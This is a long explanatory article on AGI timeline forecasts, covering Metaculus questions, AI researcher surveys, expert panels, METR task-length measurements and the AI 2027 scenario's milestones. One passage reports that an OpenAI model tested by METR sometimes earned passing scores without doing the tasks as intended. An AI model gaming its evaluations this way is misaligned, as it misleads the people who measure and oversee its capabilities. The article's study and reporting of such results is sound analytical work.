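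Still, in the 19 months between December 2024 and July 2026, the median moved 20 months later, so forecasters kept expecting weakly general AI in about two years. The title of an earlier forum post, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, includes the same two-year estimate.

A real delay in AI progress does not explain the change well. Over those months, AI won olympiad gold years before most forecasters had expected, and models improved at nearly everything the weak question tests. Forecasters may have learned that language models are worse at fast video games than they had thought, but this would explain only part of the change.

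A better explanation is that nobody has much reason to run the tests. A company that has just announced a mathematical breakthrough gains little by certifying that its model can also play an Atari game. Suppose the ability already exists, or nearly does, and each month there is the same small chance *q* that somebody demonstrates it to the judges' satisfaction. The chance that the question is still open after 24 months is (1 − *q*)²⁴. If the median wait is 24 months, this equals one half, so *q* is about 2.8%. After a month without a demonstration, the expected wait is unchanged, as with the 20-sided die in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, so the median date moves one month later.

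In August 2025 the community gave only a 2.3% chance to a date after 2200. Forecasters who thought the fine print was impossible to meet would have put a lot of probability on the question never resolving, so either most of them expect lenient judges or they haven't read the fine print. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* gives some reason to suspect they haven't read it, since it lists the strong question's two-hour Turing test among the weak question's criteria.

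New forecasters could also have shifted the medians. This is more plausible for the strong question, where the number of forecasters rose from 1,499 to 1,741 between February and August 2025 and the median date moved later by more than two years. On the weak question, the number of forecasters grew by only about 8% between July 2025 and October 2026. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a fairly small group of active users can move the median, whether or not they are new.

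Then, between July and October 2026, the wait on the weak question fell from 25 months to 10. Astra came out in that period, and so did Krug's video, which may have persuaded some people that a valid demonstration was close. But the strong question's median also came forward by about two years, and Montezuma's Revenge isn't one of its tests, so forecasters seem to have become more optimistic about AI progress in general. They may have shortened their timelines further since then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes several prominent forecasters doing so in November.

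In the October copy, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was September 23, 2026, which was already more than a month in the past. Taken literally, this means the community saw a 25% chance that someone had already publicly described a qualifying system and that the judges had yet to recognize it. That belief is coherent given how the question dates its answer, but the date could also mean that some people hadn't updated their forecasts for a while.

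### What precise criteria cost

Metaculus's median is often reported as a forecast of something other than what the question covers. In 2023, The Decoder's report on the weak question circulated under the headline *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question had not resolved by the end of January 2026. That doesn't show that the forecasters were wrong about human-like AI, because they weren't forecasting it.

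Precise criteria for AGI can be too weak or too strict. All the tests in both questions are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to carry out a month-long project, which is most of what employers would want from AGI. One Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that it was, though only a handful of people had traded in it. The market's creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might qualify. The strong question could also be too strict, because its model car requirement could keep it open for years after machines had taken over most office work.

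Metaculus's forecasts point to the second problem. In October 2026, the median forecast on a companion question was that the first superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the weak question's median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people had answered the companion question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the community seems to expect a machine far more intelligent than people before one that meets the criteria for general AI. This order makes little sense under the usual meaning of "general AI", but it is easier to understand when the criteria include assembling a toy Ferrari.

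Looser wording keeps the meaning but makes the question harder to settle. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* defines AGI as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is close to what most people mean, but a moderator has had to add a note to it. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether "industry experts" agreed. One user refused to bet on those terms, saying such experts are biased. Another bet against it because of Metaculus's criteria, citing the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system, although those criteria did not directly decide the market. *Long list of AI questions* sorts possible questions by whether anyone could settle them with reasonable effort, but calls that boundary fairly arbitrary. It suggests that fewer of its questions would suit Metaculus than Manifold, where "anything goes".

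Even a question with a numerical answer can end up annulled. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* asked about the top scores before September 2026. The ARC-AGI-2 part resolved at 91%, but Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part, probably because Epoch had replaced the faulty problem set in June and the question no longer referred to a single test. The weak AGI question has to last much longer, and it already refers to a defunct contest and an exam from before 2020.

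The strong question gives a committee the power to decide, which is a reasonable compromise. The committee can overlook a missing Loebner contest and judge whether a system really has the ability that the test was meant to measure. But forecasters then have to predict the opinions of three people, two of whom the question's author has yet to choose.

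## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Survey organizers ask many people when they expect AGI and combine their answers. No committee has to decide when AGI has arrived, because nobody has to settle the answers afterwards. But the dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, two descriptions of what looks like the same event produced dates 69 years apart.

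### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a group that includes Katja Grace, has run four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, often giving different random groups different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the results, appeared in a journal in October 2025.

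One version was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about the full automation of labor, which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Both versions told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents also had to consider what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt, so the slow adoption that separates Omar's date from Ruth's can't explain the gap.

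| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

HLMI should bring full automation, or come very close. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and talking to relatives. If machines do every task better and more cheaply, there is no part of the job that a surgeon does better. Yet *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the forecasts, finds that the combined forecast for HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the one for full automation reaches only 20% in 2051. If HLMI guarantees full automation, full automation can't be less likely than HLMI. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people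 to build AI that does everything better than humans and then "sit on that for several generations".

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. It may be a pure framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is asked. They also suggest some more specific explanations.

Respondents may think an occupation involves more than a set of tasks, such as deciding which task comes next and taking responsibility for the result. But deciding what to do next is also a task, so this explanation works only if respondents read "every task" too narrowly.

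Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This assumption could explain at most a small part of the gap. For it to explain the whole gap between a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 without a disruption and a less than 20% chance of full automation overall, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that stops AI at more than 60%.

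The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before estimating a date for full automation, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The HLMI group had no such prompt and may have pictured typical tasks. If so, the later date for full automation is arguably more careful, because "every" includes the hardest case. A future survey could test this by asking the HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

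In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered while they worked in it. Extending those rates gives a median of 19 years until human-level performance, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and much shorter than the 93 years for full automation. But this estimate is for a typical field, and full automation can't happen until the slowest field reaches human-level performance.

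Adamczewski found that the HLMI date gets far more publicity than the other date. People also cite it without its definition. A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much easier standard than the one respondents saw.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

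Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way, but in practice the second group's dates were much later. These are the median answers, before any processing, from Adamczewski's reanalysis:

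| Chance of HLMI | Wait, when asked for years | Wait, when asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |

In Grace and colleagues' processed results, the times to reach a 50% probability are 17 and 34 years, again a factor of two. The effect was in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One plausible cause is that respondents treat the numbers in a question as hints. Those who see 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that 40 years is a reasonable wait, while those who have to name a year for 90% probability must start by imagining that HLMI is almost certain to come. Neither form of the question is obviously better, and the published dates combine answers to both.

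Comparing surveys is safer than relying on any single date, because each survey used both forms of the question. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast expected a shorter wait than the combined 2022 group (34 years against 37). Researchers had therefore moved their forecasts earlier.

### From thousands of answers to one date

Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%.

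The choice between mean and median matters when respondents disagree strongly. Suppose four respondents put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 2%, 5% and 92%. The mean is 25%, although none of them believes anything close to that, and the median is 3.5%. Adamczewski found a similar pattern in the real answers for 2060, with a large majority giving full automation a very low chance and a few giving it a high one. For 2100, the answers clustered near zero and near certainty.

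He recalculated the results in several ways. His version of the original method puts full automation at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.

| What the forecast covers | How the answers are combined | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labor | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 comes from averaging the respondents' curves and may not match any individual's forecast. A minority gave full automation little chance even in the distant future, which keeps the mean probability below 80% for centuries. The gamma curves also distort some answers, because they can match two points exactly but not always three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for example, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But Adamczewski found that better-fitting curves hardly changed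 the combined dates.

Adamczewski prefers the combined forecast in the last row, partly because two headline dates let people quote whichever they like. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. A bigger problem is that nobody answered a question about tasks and occupations together, so his 2073 date doesn't forecast any particular event. Combining the forecasts also hides the disagreement between the two definitions, which is what readers most need to see. His other recommendation, to publish the spread of opinion, is easier to accept, because the middle half of respondents gave chances of automation by 2048 that ranged from 1% to 60%.

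### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts published the most recent survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. As Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, the organizers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. They analyzed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample underrepresents researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where the organizers found names. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the median for the whole field would be earlier than 2042.

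In eight years the HLMI date moved 19 years earlier and the wait fell from 45 years to 18, while the wait on Metaculus's weak question stayed at about two years. The surveys still don't show a steady trend. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 to 2050. If the series starts there, expert opinion moved later and then came back, though the dates aren't strictly comparable because that survey had its own definition and sample.

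### The LEAP panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

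- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post gives a different definition, in which a commercial system exceeds *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This definition requires more skill and sets no limit on cost, so quoting it with the panel's date attaches that date to a different event from the one the panel forecast.

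Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The 2050 is therefore a conditional date. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chance for each year:

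| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, or around 2057. This is approximate, because it treats two medians as if one person had given both answers. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI comes after 2100, that it never comes, or that it comes but the panel fails to agree on it.

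LEAP's panelists gave a later date than the researchers who gave 2042, even though LEAP's AGI should be easier to build than HLMI. It doesn't have to do physical work, it can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it can cost more than a person. The panelists also answered at least 16 months after the researchers, and had seen AI win olympiad gold in the meantime. Either they expect slower progress than the researchers, or the form of the question pushed them towards later dates. "Before 2100" may suggest a long wait, as a list ending in 40 years may have done.

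Questions about what a panel will agree on are also easy to misreport. In 2025 the Institute described one LEAP result as a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030, but the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. A panelist who is certain that 23% will choose it could think there is no chance that a majority will. The Institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that panelists will agree.

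### Forecasts from the 2022 tournament

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included some of the same questions four years earlier. Over four months in 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the Institute, reports their forecasts about AGI.

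| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labor, or AI transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |

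The superforecasters thought a machine more likely than not to pass the four tests by 2060, but gave only a 13% chance that AI could replace human labor ten years later. The comparison is imperfect because the last row comes from a questionnaire after the tournament, which offered no reward for accuracy and was answered by 78 superforecasters, against at most 34 for the four tests. Still, their forecasts gave very different impressions of how near AGI was, depending on which event the Institute asked about.

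Superforecasters in the tournament expected AI to pass the four tests 14 years later than the experts did. Hadshar reports that they disagreed more about AI than about any other subject in the tournament. Superforecasters had earned their title on short-range questions, and nobody had tested their forecasts over decades. One participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* gave the superforecasters' AGI dates little weight because they were skilled at predicting near-term political events but knew little about AI and had made very inaccurate forecasts about computing power.

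### Who was too slow

More recent forecasts have given people something to score. On questions about AI capabilities, most forecasters have expected too little.

In the April and May survey, LEAP panelists forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left, the research organization METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

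Mathematics surprised forecasters more. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. The median forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. Ten months after the report, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, Navier-Stokes, though mathematicians have not yet fully validated it. An event given a 6% chance can happen even if the forecast was reasonable, but it should make the forecaster doubt the beliefs behind it.

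In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines and sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and he thinks only by a little.

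Todd included his own mistakes. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a Millennium-type problem was about 2054.

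He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged exponential growth. When scores grow at a steady exponential rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal larger ones later.

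The praise for company leaders needs some care because, by Todd's rule of thumb, whatever they said would happen within six months took between six and 18. That error is small in months, but it is a factor of up to three, which would turn a claim that AGI is five years away into a range of five to 15 years. A participant in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* also suspected that technology executives keep moving their predictions so that the breakthrough is always equally far away. Someone who always predicts a breakthrough soon will look well calibrated whenever progress is fast.

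Some forecasters overestimated progress, even in the period that Todd covers. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, reviewed the predictions for 2025 that she had recorded in December 2024. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the set except FrontierMath, where a new OpenAI model raised the top score from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. Her main underestimate was of revenue. She predicted about $17 billion for the leading companies, and the reported figure was $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the 2024 figure she started from was too low.

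### Does skill on benchmarks carry over to AGI dates?

Older predictions were about human-level AI itself, and their errors were mostly in the other direction, with dates that were too early. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of such predictions going back decades. A large share put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to those of non-experts. Many of the predicted years had already passed.

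Todd's record and Armstrong and Sotala's can both be right, because people can underestimate what AI will score next year while being too optimistic about how soon those scores will amount to general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts can't have a track record on AGI dates, because AGI hasn't arrived under the definitions they are forecasting.

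Benchmark errors still matter because a forecaster's date for AGI depends on how fast they think AI is improving. Someone who has repeatedly underestimated that speed should probably move the date earlier. As a rough illustration, suppose that AI improves one and a half times as fast as LEAP's experts assumed. Their overall forecast would move from 2057 to 2047, because the wait from 2026 would shrink from about 31 years to about 21. That is a large change for anyone planning a career or a pension system, but it is much smaller than the 56-year gap between the forecasts for the two definitions in the latest AI Impacts survey.

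But the misses are less independent as evidence than they seem. If most of them come from doubting that the faster trend of 2024 would last, correcting that one belief would fix them. Forecasters did well on economic effects, a subject close to some definitions of AGI. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and there have been none. Someone who underestimated FrontierMath scores but was right about employment has good reason to forecast an earlier date for a machine that passes tests, but less reason to do so for machines that could replace every worker.

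Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether current methods can produce AGI. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in 2025, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. A researcher can doubt this and still expect somebody to find better methods soon, so the result doesn't show that AGI is far away, although people often quote it as evidence that it is.

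A poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers doubt current methods but still give early dates for AGI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, using "AGI" for a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% said that it already exists or will within five years. These shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the sample must have said both. The poll is too small to show what researchers in general believe.

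The meaning of "current approaches" also changes. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason was new to most of the field in 2024 and is ordinary practice in 2026. If that method, or something equally new, eventually leads to AGI, both people who doubted scaling in 2025 and people who expected AGI soon could fairly say they were right.

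## Task length and the forecast of an automated coder

A forecaster can measure how fast AI is improving at one kind of work and extend the trend, instead of asking people when AGI will arrive. The best-known measure for this is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, used time horizons to forecast when AI would take over programming at the leading AI companies, which did not require settling what AGI means.

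### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and cybersecurity specialists to do each task as fast as they can. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. An AI model with tools then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

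P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the length of a task, P(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and *b* controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%, so *H* is the 50% time horizon.

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's task length at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success. Its estimate for 80% success was 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported. Those two points make *b* about 0.58, which puts the Anthropic model's chance of completing an eight-hour task at 43% on the curve.

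Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

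### The measurements so far

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The earlier estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new tasks alone raised it by more than half. METR notes that most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide.

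*AI 2027* and many other forecasts started from the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are about four months.

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Few of METR's tasks are that long. If a model completes most of the longest ones, the data don't show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few tasks.

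Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model sometimes got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than the distance from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a month of work.

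### From twelve hours to a month

A month of work is 167 hours by the count of METR's Megan Kinniment, as reported by 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*. Getting there from 12 hours takes

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date, counting from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | early 2027 |
| 4 months | 15 months | spring 2027 |
| 7 months | 27 months | spring 2028 |

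All three dates are soon, but they are for a 50% success rate on software tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objected in 2025 to the 50% bar and to measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people. Models that could write complicated programs had failed at tasks that take people seconds, such as finding the letter *r* in "strawberry".

METR answers the concern about the success rate by noting that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar speeds, so a stricter standard delays the date without changing the trend. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a delay of 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months per doubling. This answer gets weaker as the standard rises. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which mostly shows how unreliable the curve is so far from its data. METR doesn't publish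 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because each is self-contained and a computer can score it. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

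METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined work outside software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. If a model's horizon at some job is a hundred times shorter than at programming, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at four months per doubling. Untidy work therefore delays automation by a few years if horizons there grow as fast as in software, and by much longer if they don't. The comparison across domains used rougher data than the software study, so it can't settle which is true.

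### An event that doesn't depend on the word AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, where he wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with the superforecaster Eli Lifland and others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in 2027, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

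The project now forecasts three main milestones before superintelligence:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project labels this "AGI" on some of its charts.

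An automated coder is a much narrower target than AGI, but it matters because faster coding could speed up all later AI progress. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so a company could have an automated coder and still employ engineers if the two did better together than either did alone. This also makes the milestone hard to observe, because no company is likely to have to choose between AI alone and people alone, and outsiders would have to guess which it would choose.

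The project's model forecasts the date of the milestone using effective compute, the computation used in training adjusted for better software. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computation doubles effective compute. The project estimates how the time horizon has grown with effective compute and judges what horizon an automated coder would need. It then projects when effective compute will reach the required level, given the supply of chips and researchers and the help that AI gives.

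The task horizon required of an automated coder is a judgment, and changing it moves the forecast date. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of work to one, at 80% success. This removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), which brings the date forward by six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or by 11 months if it doubles every seven. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so this judgment could account for a third or more of the change. One of his reasons, according to AI Futures Project's account of the forecasters' disagreements, is that AI might only need to handle tasks long enough for its own improvement to outpace the demand for longer ones. Lifland wrote that he did not fully understand this argument.

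### The shape of the curve

The largest sensitivity in the original *AI 2027* forecast was to the assumed trend. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The blogger titotal published a long critique in June 2025, arguing that this assumption did most of the work. If the first doubling takes *d* months, then *N* doublings take

d × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) / 0.1

As *N* grows, this approaches 10*d* from below. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. The next table starts from 3 hours 6 minutes, the 80% horizon that METR added while LEAP's panelists were answering their survey in spring 2026.

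| Horizon required | Doublings | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 5.8 | 23 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 9.3 | 37 months | 25 months |
| 3 years | 10.9 | 44 months | 27 months |
| infinite | – | never | 40 months |

On the accelerating curve, Kokotajlo's cut in the required task length from three years to one moves the forecast only two months earlier, instead of six. People who expect that curve can therefore disagree about the definition and still give almost the same date.

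One argument for acceleration is that a person who can do a two-year project can usually do a four-year one, so the last doublings may need less new skill than the first. But METR found in 2025 that a steady exponential fitted the measured horizons much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. This argument is about tasks far longer than any METR has, though, so the data can't yet support or refute it.

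In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to share part of titotal's concern. They wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that the shape of the trend could lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two other methods, which extrapolate trends in AI company revenue and in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They favor the coding uplift method.

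In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

Uplift captures the milestone's meaning better than task length does, but nobody measures it well. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An Anthropic staff survey from April gave an average of 4 times. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. Their agreement is limited evidence for those dates, because the same people chose the inputs and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute.

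### The revisions, and the date of 2034

Both men have changed their median forecasts several times, and often the milestone they were forecasting too. In this table, "AGI" means top-expert-dominating AI or something close to it.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | around 2030 | 2035 |
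| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | – |
| January 2026 | AGI | – | 2035 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Even when *AI 2027* was published, neither Lifland's nor Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. Lifland moved his to 2033 that July, after corrections to the model and a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75%.

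The forecasts since August 2026 are also conditional on companies going as fast as they technically can, so a government limit or a voluntary pause would not prove them wrong.

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed his forecast back to 2034, and some readers took this as his date for AGI. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays The Guardian's story, gives 2034 as the date for *superintelligence* and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. These dates may have come from Lifland's settings, which the project's website used by default, rather than from Kokotajlo, whose median for the automated coder was late 2029. In a post archived by Longterm Wiki, the project's authors complained of substantial errors in the coverage. They switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce the confusion.

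In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, also gives a median of 2034, but for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs. He puts only a 50% chance on AI actually doing even half of those jobs within the following ten years. The same kind of delay separates Omar's date from Ruth's.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The move to 2027 came mainly from a METR report on Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, growth was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8,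 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff estimated a far larger effect in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

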